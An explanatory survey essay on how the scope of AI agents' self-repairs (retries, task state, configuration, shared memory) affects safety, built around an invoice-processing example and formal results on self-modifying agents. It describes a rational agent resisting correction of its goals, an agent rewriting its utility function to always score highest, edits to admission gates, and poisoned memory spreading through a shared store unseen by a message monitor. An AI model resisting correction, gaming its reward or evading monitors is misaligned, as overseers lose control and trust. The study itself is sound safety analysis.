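# The scope of self-modification in multi-agent systems and its safety implications

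## What an agent can change when it repairs itself

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop and equips with tools, such as a database query or a payment system, so that it can act as well as answer. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and control flow. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines an agentic system as a language model plus its harness. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or read and write shared state.

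Agents fail often, mostly through ordinary mistakes. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026), the baseline agent solved just over half of its tasks on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, such as those of an airline. It failed the rest through errors like a bad tool call, a missing confirmation or steps in the wrong order. Many systems now let agents try to fix such failures themselves. A self-repair is a change an agent makes to its own conduct or state in response to a failure. If the change outlasts the current task, it is also a self-modification, which is any lasting change an agent makes to itself.

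The safety of a self-repair depends a good deal on its scope, the kind of state it may alter. A repair can simply repeat a step and alter nothing, or it can alter the state of the current task, the agent's own lasting configuration, or memory that other agents read. Scope differs from reach, which is the set of agents and later tasks whose behaviour a change can affect.

Suppose three agents handle a company's invoices. The intake agent reads each invoice and fills in a record, the payment agent pays what the record shows, and the reporting agent compiles the monthly accounts. An invoice for 4,800 arrives with no currency on it. The intake agent queries the supplier database, but the query times out. The agent could repair this failure in four ways.

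| Scope | Repair | How long the change lasts | Who reads it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | Call the lookup again | There is no change | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Task state | Write "EUR" into this invoice's record | Until the task ends | Agents working on this invoice | Restore an earlier checkpoint of the task |
| Configuration | Add "assume euros" to its own instructions | Until someone removes it | The intake agent | Restore the previous version |
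| Shared memory | Write "assume euros" where all three agents read it | Until someone removes it | All three agents | Remove the entry and whatever other agents derived from it |

### Repairs that end with the task

Retrying a failed call leaves no lasting change except a log entry. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a component that does this in a multi-agent runtime. When a tool call fails outright, the component gives a language model one attempt to fix the call, in a separate context of 512 tokens, and then runs the call again. It has no trial period and no way to reverse the repair. Sidik and colleagues justify this by arguing that, at worst, a bad repair leaves the task to fail just as it would have without the repair.

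That reasoning is sound for the currency lookup, which only reads data, but less sound for calls that act on the world. If the payment agent sends a transfer, loses the confirmation to a timeout and sends the transfer again, the company pays twice, which would not have happened if the agent had stopped at the timeout. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that text that exists only for one model call can still drive an irreversible action, so being short-lived does not justify weaker checks on what it may do.

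Task state is the plan, intermediate results and working files of the current task, which the system discards when the task ends. Suppose the intake agent finds the matching purchase order, sees that it is in euros, and fills in the currency field. The payment agent reads that record a few minutes later. In a multi-agent system, several agents can read even a repair to task state, but the repair lasts only as long as the task. If the purchase order was wrong, one payment goes out in the wrong currency, but the next invoice is unaffected.

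Such repairs usually rely on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the task at an earlier moment. In *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026), a model receives a diagnosis of the failure and the history of the run, and must check the diagnosis against the history before it acts. If it confirms the failure, it rolls the run back to the earliest checkpoint where the problem began and attaches guidance for a new attempt. Otherwise it continues the run, using guidance from a previous rollback if there is any. In the invoice case, restoring a checkpoint would clear the currency field but would not reverse a payment that had already left the bank.

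### Repairs that outlast it

An agent's configuration is everything that lasts and that only that agent reads: its instructions, rules, private memory, code and skills. Skills are packaged instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. A configuration change can have the same wording as a temporary adjustment. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A reminder to run the tests is a temporary adjustment if the agent uses it only for the current submission. If the agent keeps the reminder in its prompt, it becomes a configuration change, because it affects every later task.

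The rule need not sit in the prompt permanently. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a design in which a second agent reads the trace of a failed task, identifies the cause (such as a wrong date format in a call to a service) and writes a short lesson into long-term memory. On later tasks, the system retrieves lessons from similar tasks and adds them to the model's prompt. The model's weights never change. A lesson that read "assume euros" would be retrieved for any later invoice that looked like the first one, so a lesson learned from a French supplier's invoice could be wrongly applied to a Swiss supplier's invoice in francs.

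The payment and reporting agents never read this rule, but they work from records that the intake agent filled in with it. A configuration change therefore affects more agents than those that read it. Because only the intake agent reads this rule, correcting that agent is enough to make later records right, though the old ones still need attention.

Because a lasting rule can spoil many tasks, developers may add an admission gate, a check outside the agent that decides whether a proposed change may last. They may also rerun protected cases, which are tasks that worked before the change, to see whether they still work. If a bad rule gets through anyway, the remedy is rollback, which means restoring the state that existed before the change. The difficulty of rollback depends mostly on whether anyone kept the old version, a distinction Wang and Qi include in their definitions. If a copy exists,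 the system can simply write it back. Otherwise, it has to generate the undo as a new change, which must pass the same gate that let the mistake through. The coding agent in *Ouroboros* (2026), which develops its own core code, records its changes in the version-control system Git, partly so that they can be inspected and reversed.

Shared memory is a lasting store that one agent writes and other agents read. When the rule is stored there, the other two agents apply it to their own inputs, as well as receiving the intake agent's output. The payment agent treats a refund with no stated currency as euros, and the reporting agent does the same with a batch of travel expenses. Neither was given the invoice that prompted the rule, or the information that the rule began as a workaround for a database timeout.

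They may also write entries of their own. If the reporting agent notes in the monthly summary that "all suppliers bill in euros", that note is a derived entry, meaning a summary, rule or record produced from an earlier memory entry. Deleting the original entry, "assume euros", does not remove it. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with poisoned memories, where quarantining the original does not by itself neutralise a skill generated from it, a copy in a workflow rule or its entry in the search index. Properly undoing a change to shared memory therefore requires a record of what was derived from each entry.

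### Persistence, authority and reversibility

A narrow repair can be more dangerous than a wide one, so the order of the table is not a scale of danger. Three other properties of a change also affect how dangerous it is, and they vary partly independently of its scope.

Persistence is how long a change keeps its influence. It tends to grow with scope but doesn't have to. An operator could let the agents post notices in shared memory that expire after an hour ("supplier database down, hold invoices without a currency"), while a private rule in the intake agent's instructions might stay there for years. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates how long an update stays influential from what the system may modify. It adds a third dimension, loop closure, which is how far the system proposes, selects and commits changes without outside intervention.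 In the paper's words, the three "need not increase together".

Authority concerns how readers may use an entry, and in particular whether they treat it as a fact or as an instruction. Compare two things the intake agent could write into shared memory:

- "The last twelve invoices from this supplier were in euros."
- "Assume euros."

Both sentences have the same scope and could last equally long. But the sentence about twelve invoices gives an agent evidence that it can compare with the supplier's bank details, while "assume euros" gives it an order it has no basis for judging.

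Chen and colleagues show how the effect of the same sentence, "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more", depends on where it appears. On a web page it is an untrusted claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, in a workflow policy it can route many later tasks, and in a template for tool calls it may determine what the agent buys. They conclude that permission to store an item is separate from permission to act on it, and that a system should check the permission to act at the moment of use, against the current task and user.

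Agents can easily lose the distinction in practice because they summarise what they store. Chen and colleagues cite AuthMemBench, a benchmark that keeps a statement and the later task fixed and varies only the authority of the statement's source. It shows how consolidation into memory can preserve what somebody said while erasing whether it was a fact about the user, an attested observation or a standing instruction. For example, "The clerk thought it was probably euros" may be stored as "euros". *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states the related principle that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". If the intake agent writes itself a currency converter, that does not give it the right to move money with it.

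Whether a change can be reversed depends on what copies exist and what has happened since. If a shared store keeps a full version history, an operator can remove a bad entry with one command, as long as no agent has used it yet. A duplicate bank transfer has the narrowest possible scope but may be impossible to recover. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* describes this limit in terms of a recovery model, in which rollback covers only effects the system can restore. In most invoice systems, that model would cover the ledger but not the bank.

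In ordinary systems, persistence, authority and scope all increase along the path that Chen and colleagues trace from web text through memory and skill to an effect in the world. Reversibility and observability, the ease with which somebody can inspect the item, do not change steadily in either direction. Scope is therefore a fair first guess at how long a change will last and how much authority it will carry, but a poor guide to whether anyone can undo it.

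### Earlier classifications of self-repair

Engineers were classifying self-repair long before language models could do it. *Elements of the Self-Healing System Problem Space* (Koopman, 2003) followed a 2002 workshop where researchers had quite different views of what "self-healing" meant. It divides the subject into four categories. The fault model specifies which faults the system should survive, and the system response includes detection and recovery. System completeness covers gaps in the design and in what the designers and the system know about it, and design context covers the remaining circumstances, such as how strongly the components interact.

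Koopman's list of responses includes retrying an operation, with the original resources or with others, and rolling back to a checkpoint. He contrasts these with "heavier-weight" responses such as reconfiguring the whole architecture. Retries and repairs to task state are therefore old ideas, and so is the worry about side effects. Koopman observes that one can heal a component without concern for the others only if the system is completely "linear", meaning that its behaviour is composed entirely of the behaviour of its parts. He has a heading for systems that change over time, but none for who will later read what a repair wrote. The omission is reasonable for the systems he had in mind, since rebooting a server does not produce advice that other servers will read.

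Sidik and colleagues group recent work on language-model agents by what a system modifies about itself. They call systems that modify the current execution path self-healing, and systems that modify skills and knowledge self-improving. The third group changes the structure of agents or the composition of the team. This grouping puts retries and task-state repairs in the same category and has no separate category for memory that several agents read. Unlike the four scopes, it includes a category for changes to the team.

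They also match safeguards to the scope of a change, which few of the other classifications do. Their own system can split an overloaded agent into two specialists. Because a bad split would degrade many later tasks, the new arrangement first runs in the background on the next five tasks while the old one keeps answering users. It takes over only if its success rate is at least as good and it is either faster or exposes less sensitive data. The system repairs a failed tool call immediately, as described above, without a trial. They justify this difference by comparing the worst cases, but the duplicate payment example suggests that calls with outside effects should be an exception.

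Pu and colleagues classify changes by the function of the changed part. A prompt that governs how the agent does its tasks belongs to its policy. A rule for choosing which past runs to train on belongs to the way the policy is learned, and a procedure for revising such rules belongs to a further level. The instruction "assume euros" is part of the task policy whether one agent reads it or three do, so this scheme does not separate configuration from shared memory. Unlike the four scopes, it distinguishes changes to the process that produces later changes.

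Other recent classifications make some of the same distinctions. Gong and colleagues distinguish local improvement within one episode, persistent adaptation, and recursive development, in which the system changes its own procedures for generating or accepting updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has five types, four defined by which component of a single agent changes and one that applies to a population of agents. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) comes closest to ordering changes by reach, in a passage about changes with "different radii of effect": a script made for one task affects one branch of the work, a new trigger for a skill can affect many tasks, and a change to an evaluator or to permissions can reshape the entire system.

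This section covers retry, task state, configuration and shared memory in that order for ease of explanation, though none of these works does so. The order is useful because it sorts changes by whether the state survives the task and which agents can read it, both of which an operator can usually find out.

### Where the four scopes blur

Both of those things can change after the repair. Suppose the intake agent has built up thirty private skills, including one for filling in missing currencies, and an administrator later gives the payment agent access to the library to avoid duplicate work. The skills have now moved from configuration to shared memory without anyone editing them, and if an admission gate approved them, it did so for a single reader. Chen and colleagues report a hostile version of this from MAPLE-Guard, a study of shared memory. An agent retrieves a poisoned entry from its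 private memory and promotes it to the shared store, where agents that never observed the original attack reuse it. No malicious message needs to pass between agents at the moment of harm, so a monitor that watches only their messages could miss it.

A private memory can also gain readers when the agent that owns it splits in two. In the system of Sidik and colleagues, the two new agents divide the old agent's memory between them. If both need an entry, both receive it, unless it is at one of the two highest of five privacy levels. Those entries go to at most one agent, a rule meant to limit the places from which they can leak. A mistaken entry of low sensitivity, such as "assume euros", would still pass to both agents if both needed it.

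The line between task state and lasting state isn't firm either. If the intake agent corrects the currency in a temporary working file, the correction disappears when the task ends. If it makes the same correction in the company ledger, the correction stays, and later agents or human auditors may take it as settled. Even a retry leaves a trace in the logs, and platforms like the one Wang and Qi built use those traces to derive changes to the agent. A few hundred logged retries of the currency lookup could well lead to a new rule for the agent.

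Model weights fit the scheme worst. A system that fine-tunes the model on an agent's past runs makes a lasting change but leaves no entry that anyone can read. If only the intake agent uses that model, the change behaves like a configuration change. If all three agents call the same model, the update affects all of them, and an operator could not find its cause by searching the shared memory.

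## Theoretical arguments about narrow and wide changes

A simple multiplication gives the usual reason for worrying about wide changes. The expected number of bad decisions from a lasting change is

e × r × n × d

where e is the share of cases in which the change is wrong, r is the number of agents that read it, n is how often each reader uses it per day, and d is the number of days until somebody discovers the mistake. Take the rule "assume euros" from the invoice example. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, three agents read it, each uses it 200 times a day and an accountant notices after ten days, the expected number of bad decisions is 0.05 × 3 × 200 × 10 = 300. If only the intake agent reads it, the number is 100.

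The factor d separates lasting changes from temporary ones. For a repair to task state, d is usually minutes rather than days. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the designer of an agent that forgets everything between tasks can argue for its safety one task at a time, on the grounds that the agent behaves well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. That argument fails once stored state can shape later actions, because a mistake may already be in memory when the clean prompt arrives.

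### What the multiplication assumes

The formula uses the same error rate for every reader. This is doubtful for "assume euros", which the intake agent wrote for supplier invoices. If the rule is wrong for 5% of invoices, 10% of refunds and 30% of travel expenses, the total is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30) × 200 × 10 = 900 bad decisions, three times the original estimate. A wide change can therefore do more harm than the formula predicts, because it reaches agents whose work its author never saw.

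The formula also assumes that the number of readers doesn't affect the time to discovery. More readers could shorten it. If each reader has a one in ten chance per day of exposing the mistake, a single reader takes ten days on average. Three readers have a combined chance of 27% per day and take 3.7 days on average, so the total is about 111, barely more than with one reader. But discovery could also take longer if the intake and reporting agents follow the same wrong rule, because their figures would agree and seem to confirm the mistake. If the reporting agent worked out currencies for itself, its figures would differ from the intake agent's records, and somebody might investigate.

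Sharing a rule also makes failures rarer but larger, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the 5% is the chance that the rule is wrong everywhere, for instance because the company has moved its business to Switzerland. The expected number of bad decisions is still 300, but there is now a 5% chance of 6,000 and a 95% chance of none. If the three agents had each written their own rule, with independent 5% chances of error, the average would again be 300. The chance that at least one rule was wrong would rise to 14%, but the chance that all three were wrong would be about one in 8,000.

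Other simplifications are that the number of readers stays fixed, whereas epidemic models of spread let it grow, and that the total excludes derived entries and any payment that relies on a wrong record.

The same multiplication applies to the benefits. Over the ten days, "assume euros" produces 0.95 × 3 × 200 × 10 = 5,700 correct decisions with three readers and 1,900 with one. The ratio of good decisions to bad is 19 to 1 either way. Widening the rule from one reader to three therefore triples its net effect, which is a benefit if a bad decision does less than 19 times as much harm as a good one does good, and a loss if it does more.

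The argument for starting with a narrow change is that nobody knows e in advance. Trying the rule on the intake agent alone for ten days prevents 200 bad decisions by the other two agents, but also 3,800 good ones. This is worthwhile if each mistake sends money to the wrong place, but not if mistakes do little harm.

### Why wider is not always worse

The multiplication includes the number of decisions but not the harm each one causes, so it fails badly for the narrowest scope. When the payment agent repeats a transfer after a timeout, the company pays twice because of one wrong decision by one agent, without any change to configuration or memory.

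Suppose the transfer is for 4,800 euros, and the bank has already made it in 30% of such timeouts. Retrying without checking then overpays by 0.3 × 4,800 = 1,440 euros on average. If an accountant can correct wrong currency labels for two euros each, 300 of them cost 600 euros, provided nobody has yet made a payment based on them. The retry is worse even though the currency rule has three readers and lasts ten days.

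*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes blind writes from read-modify-writes, which explains which retries are dangerous. A blind write sets a value that doesn't depend on what was there before, such as "set the currency field to EUR", so repeating it is harmless. A read-modify-write builds on the existing state, such as adding an entry to a list, so repeating it adds a second entry. A bank transfer is a read-modify-write. The company can make it safe to repeat by giving each payment a fixed identifier, if the bank treats a second request with the same identifier as the same payment. The design of the payment tool then makes the retry safe, without changing the scope of the repair.

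A change can also be too narrow. If the intake agent starts writing dates with the day first while the payment agent still reads the month first, an invoice due on 4 March gets paid on 3 April. The new format may be sensible, but it works only if both agents adopt it together. If the intake agent learns that a fraudster has sent false bank details for a supplier but keeps this warning in its private memory, the payment agent might still pay the fraudster.

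### When a rational agent keeps its goals

The multiplication takes the change as given, but a separate body of theory covers which changes an agent would choose to make to itself. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

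In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent acts on the world and can also choose any new policy or utility function to govern its next step. A policy maps everything that has happened so far to an action, and a utility function assigns a value between 0 and 1 to what has happened. Everitt and colleagues measure the agent's performance by its original utility function, and compare three ways it might calculate the value of an action.

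| Value function | Which goals judge the future | Which policy the agent expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either the current or the future one | Seeks it | An agent that cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | The current one | Indifferent | Accidental damage to itself |
| Realistic | Its current goals | The one it will actually have | Avoids harmful changes | Resistance to correction |

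One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the change, because every future would then have the highest possible value. An ignorant agent is indifferent, because it predicts its later moves as if the change had no effect on them. A realistic agent declines, because its future self would have no reason to win at chess.

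The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. If the current policy is optimal by the original goals, it never picks a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so that choice would lower expected value. The next policy is therefore optimal too. The result covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it does not show that the original goals were good. A realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its goals, which is why Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as an unsolved problem.

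For the intake agent, something like the ignorant case seems most likely. A language model that can't find the currency on an invoice may add "assume euros" to its instructions so that it can finish, without considering how the rule will affect the next thousand invoices. It could do this without wanting to change its goals. The relevant safeguard is to make the agent, or something outside it, predict how the new rule will affect later tasks.

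### Agents that choose imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and found that the guarantee degrades sharply.

They consider an agent that discounts the future, multiplying the value of anything by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. Since each step is worth at most 1, the most it can gain in total is 1/(1−γ). Their imperfect agent, called an ε-optimizer, makes choices whose expected total value is at most ε below the best possible. If such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss looking forward from step t can be as large as

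min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

The reason is short. At step 1, a loss of size δ that begins at step t matters only γ^(t−1) × δ to the agent. A choice that costs it no more than ε at step 1 can therefore allow a later loss of ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the largest possible total is 100, and the bound on the loss grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss |
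|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 101 | 0.27 |
| 301 | 2.0 |
| 501 | 15 |
| 689 | 100 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing an agent that acts perfectly up to a certain step and then switches to policies that achieve nothing. With these numbers, the switch happens around step 688. A failure that distant lowers the agent's value, measured from the start, by less than a tenth of a point. An ε-optimizer that cannot modify itself stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, so it avoids this decline.

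If an agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discounting, its error doesn't grow over time, because it never adopts a successor that looks worse by its own nearly correct standards. The resulting loss isn't always small, though. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the utility function reduces utility by at most 0.2 out of 100, but for an error of 0.001 in the agent's predictions, the upper bound on the loss is about 18.

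These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents will decline this way. Their model has no human who can correct the agent, so it describes a system without admission gates or rollback. It also allows unlimited self-modification over an unlimited future. The most useful lesson is that the loss grows faster when the agent cares less about later steps. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the agent can lose everything by step 45. An agent that gets credit only for finishing the current invoice is an extreme case, since it has no stake in later invoices.

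### Self-edits that destroy the ability to learn

A change might serve the agent's goals on every case it has seen and still leave it worse at learning from new ones. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension: the reasons for which an agent accepts an edit can conflict with the conditions it needs to keep learning. They describe the learner by five parts, any of which it might edit:

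- the algorithm (A), meaning its rules for updating itself
- the representation (H), meaning the family of predictors it can choose from, which saved memories can enlarge
- the architecture (Z), meaning how information flows between its components
- the substrate (F), meaning the machine it runs on and how its memory works
- the metacognitive rule (M), which selects and approves edits

Their central result concerns learnability in a strict sense. A family of predictors is learnable if some procedure, given enough examples from any source, will with high probability come close to the best predictor in the family. Whether a family is learnable depends on its capacity, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way.

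For example, suppose the intake agent uses rules of the form "assume euros, except for the suppliers on this list, who bill in francs". If the list can hold at most ten names, the VC dimension is ten, and a reasonable number of past invoices will show which suppliers belong on it. If both the list and the number of suppliers can grow without limit, some list will match any past record perfectly, including its typing errors, so a perfect match doesn't help predict which currency the next supplier will use.

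Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the capacity of everything the agent could reach through edits it would accept has a fixed limit. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. For example, one list of exceptions is a fixed rule with a capacity of zero, but the collection of all possible lists has unlimited capacity.

The stronger result, that an agent will destroy its ability to learn, needs more assumptions. The agent must always be able to find an edit that adds capacity without worsening its fit to the evidence, and its utility function must reward capacity for its own sake. Few developers would deliberately build in such a reward. Wang and colleagues reply with the weaker claim that an agent without this reward can still cross the boundary if nothing limits its edits.

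Their proposed safeguard, the Two-Gate rule, is a mathematical version of an admission gate. It accepts an edit only if the new version stays within a capacity limit fixed in advance and reduces the error on separate test data by more than 2ε + τ. Here ε is the margin of statistical error in the test (not the ε of Tětek and colleagues) and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted edit reduces the true error by at least τ. If the agent's error rate starts at 20%, the lowest achievable rate is 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 15 edits.

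The guarantee requires a lot of data. The margin ε is roughly the square root of (K + log(1/δ))/n, where K is the capacity limit, δ the accepted chance of failure and n the number of test cases. For the list of ten exceptions, with a 5% chance of failure and 1,300 test invoices, the margin is about 10 percentage points, ignoring a constant that the theory leaves unspecified. The gate would therefore reject any edit that cut the measured error by less than 20 points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 130,000 invoices. Worst-case bounds of this kind are often far too pessimistic, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for modern deep learning, but a handful of passing tests is clearly far fewer than the theorem requires.

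The rule also fails if the agent can edit the gate. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that enforcement must sit outside what the agent can change. They also worry that an agent could keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. Their evidence is a small simulation with artificial data. After a correction, a learner that kept optimising past a set limit improved by 0.0044, while one that stopped improved by 0.0050. The reported spread around each figure is over 0.003, so the difference is only suggestive.

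### Which premises hold for language-model agents

The three theories describe idealised agents, and several of their premises fail for systems like the invoice agents.

| Premise | Theory that uses it | Does it hold for language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always picks the best action | Everitt and colleagues | No, they make ordinary mistakes often |
| The agent knows how an edit will change its later behaviour | Everitt and colleagues | Only in part |
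| The environment doesn't respond to the edit itself | Everitt and colleagues; Tětek and colleagues | Plausible for private configuration, false for shared memory |
| Nobody corrects the agent from outside | Tětek and colleagues | No, if operators use gates and rollback |
| The agent discounts the future at a constant rate | Tětek and colleagues | Usually it has no explicit rate |
| Examples come independently from one unchanging source | Wang and colleagues | Rarely, since customers, suppliers and other agents change |
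| Edits affect one part of the learner at a time | Wang and colleagues, in most of their results | Often not, since one repair may change instructions, code and memory |
| A valid limit on capacity is available | Wang and colleagues, for the Two-Gate rule | An open problem for agents that edit several parts |

It is also unclear what counts as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a function of the whole history, so an algorithm that learns from experience by a fixed method does not modify its policy. By that definition, an agent that saves "assume euros" to a file and later reads it may just be learning, since the model that interprets the file hasn't changed. An agent that rewrites the code of its harness is more clearly modifying itself. The distinction matters less for safety than for the theorems, because assuming euros leads to an error on the next Swiss invoice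 whether or not saving the note counts as self-modification.

The results of Tětek and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues seem most useful as warnings. Language-model agents do choose imperfectly and select edits on limited evidence, but the numerical bounds shouldn't be applied to them. None of the three theories includes the number of readers as a variable, so none supports the claim that a shared change is worse than a private one. They concern an agent changing itself, which in practice mostly means changing its configuration.

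The scope of a change matters for the third premise in the table. Once the intake agent writes its rule into shared memory, the other agents respond to the rule itself, so the theorems of Everitt and Tětek no longer apply as stated. One could instead treat the entry as an ordinary action on the world, but then the agent would have to predict how every other reader will use it.

### Two agents editing one entry

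Shared memory also allows a failure that a single agent working alone cannot have. In a lost update, two agents read the same version of an entry, each changes it, and the later write erases the earlier one. It could happen to the currency rule like this:

| Time | What happens | Shared entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The intake agent reads the entry | "Assume euros." |
| 10:00:05 | The reporting agent reads the entry | "Assume euros." |
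| 10:00:40 | The intake agent saves an exception for Swiss suppliers | "Assume euros. Swiss suppliers bill in francs." |
| 10:01:10 | The reporting agent saves a rule for travel expenses | "Assume euros. For travel, use the currency on the receipt." |

Both edits were improvements, and both agents received confirmation that their writes had succeeded. But the Swiss exception has disappeared, and the intake agent has no reason to check for it. Such an overwrite can also undo a human correction. If an operator deletes "assume euros" at 10:00:50, the reporting agent's write twenty seconds later restores it.

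Database engineers have known about lost updates for decades. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers of multi-agent systems should make such conflicts a priority, and explains why language models make them more likely. An agent may think for seconds or minutes between reading and writing, while the tool call takes milliseconds. If other agents write to an entry twelve times an hour, at random moments, there is an 18% chance that one of them changes it while an agent thinks for one minute. For a program that takes ten milliseconds, the chance is about one in 30,000.

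*S-Bus*, a 2026 preprint on coordinating shared state, reports a direct test in which four agents wrote to the same key at once and the store kept only the last write. Silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. Because the test was built to cause conflicts, it shows that nothing stopped the overwrites but does not estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

The standard remedy is for the store to accept a write only if the entry hasn't changed since the writer read it. At 10:01:10 it would reject the reporting agent's version, and the agent would read the entry again and add its travel rule to the Swiss exception. Redoing a two-line note takes little work, but redoing a long task can take a lot. Lyu and colleagues tested ten workloads chosen for heavy conflict and found that discarding and redoing an agent's work after each conflict was slower than letting the agents take turns, and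 used 1.83 times as many tokens. Locking everything an agent had read was only 4% faster than taking turns, because agents read widely, hold their locks for minutes and wait for each other.

One system notifies an agent when somebody has changed something it relied on, and lets it decide which of its steps to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, with correctness within 5%. However, the system relies on the agent's judgement, and in 5% of trials with a cheap model, the agent misjudged whether a notice was relevant.

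Version checks also miss conflicts in meaning. If one agent adds "Swiss suppliers bill in francs" and another later adds "all suppliers bill in euros" as a separate entry, neither overwrites the other, so the store accepts both. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) notes that memory shared by several agents still has no formal definition of consistency, partly because such conflicts are often about what the entries mean.

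### Edits that change other agents' surroundings

Agents can disrupt each other even when they never write to the same place. Lyu and colleagues observed a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a set of machines that run a company's software services. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version, while a second had to set up a small trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the cluster ended up with a new copy of the faulty version, ready to serve customers at the next release.

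The copy would have been sound if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order. The fault came from how their steps interleaved, and giving each agent its own files or entries to write would not have prevented it.

The same can happen slowly, through lasting changes. Yang and colleagues define an agent's environment to include everything that other agents can alter. The payment agent's environment therefore includes the records it receives from the intake agent. Suppose the payment agent has learned to check the supplier's bank details when an invoice's currency field is blank. Of the 200 invoices a day with a blank field, ten are not in euros, and the check catches nine of them. Then the intake agent adopts "assume euros" as a private rule and fills in every blank. The payment agent sees no blanks, so it stops checking, and wrong payments rise from one a day to ten.

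If tested alone, the intake agent would probably pass after this change, since it completes more records and 95% of the new entries are right. The payment agent would also still pass its own tests if its developers had collected them while the field was often blank. The learning theory above assumes that examples come from an unchanging source. That assumption can fail when several agents modify themselves, because each agent's past experience may describe earlier versions of the others.

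## Experiments on retries and repairs within one task

Retrying a failed call is the narrowest repair. A well-built harness classifies the failure before retrying, because only some failures resolve on their own. A call that timed out may succeed a second later, but a request with a missing field will fail no matter how often the agent resends it.

If a failure may be temporary, the harness waits before calling again. It usually uses exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure (one second, then two, then four). A small random delay is added to keep many clients from retrying at the same moment. The harness also caps the number of attempts. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 20%, three attempts all fail in 0.8% of cases and five in 0.03%, so the first few attempts provide most of the benefit.

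Calls that change something also need an idempotency key, the fixed identifier mentioned earlier that makes a payment safe to repeat. For a transfer by the payment agent, it works like this:

1. Before the first call, the harness creates a key for this payment and saves it in the task state.
2. The harness sends the transfer with the key. The bank moves the money and stores the key with the result.
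3. If the confirmation gets lost, the harness repeats the call with the same key.
4. The bank finds the key and returns the stored result without moving any money.

Reusing the same key for each retry prevents a double payment. If the language model makes up a new key for each call, the bank will treat the calls as two payments. The harness should therefore create the key instead of the model.

Keys don't help when the harness switches to another provider. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a router that stores the available tools as a weighted graph. When a tool fails, the router sets its weight to infinity and computes the shortest remaining path. If the payment service Stripe goes down, for example, the refund goes through Razorpay. Across 19 scenarios, the router needed 9 calls to a language model, while an agent that consulted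 the model at every step needed 123 and was no more accurate. But the router counts a timeout as a failure. If Stripe made the refund but the confirmation got lost, the customer gets the money twice, because Razorpay has no record of Stripe's key.

Repeating a call cannot fix a wrong plan. The calculation above assumes that failures are random, but a wrong plan fails every time. It may not even produce an error. If the intake agent looks up the wrong supplier, the call succeeds and returns the wrong currency, so nothing triggers a retry. Retrying the whole task can help, because a language model's output varies and the model may choose a better plan the second time.

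### Matching the repair to the failure

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested whether it helps to diagnose a failure before responding. Their orchestrator, the part of the harness that coordinates an agent's steps, uses eight classes of failure:

| Failure class | Typical sign | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool unavailable | Timeout, rate limit | Wait and retry, use an equivalent tool, plan around it |
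| Invalid arguments | Missing field, wrong type | Correct the arguments |
| Malformed output | Empty or partial response | Ask for corrected output, use another tool |
| Wrong tool | Irrelevant output | Replan the step, choose another tool |
| Stale or insufficient context | Outdated documents | Retrieve again, query another source |
| Contradictory evidence | Two sources disagree | Check an independent source |
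| Failed verification | Unsupported claim | Find evidence, write the answer again |
| Control loop | Repeated actions, no progress | Stop, replan from a checkpoint, escalate |

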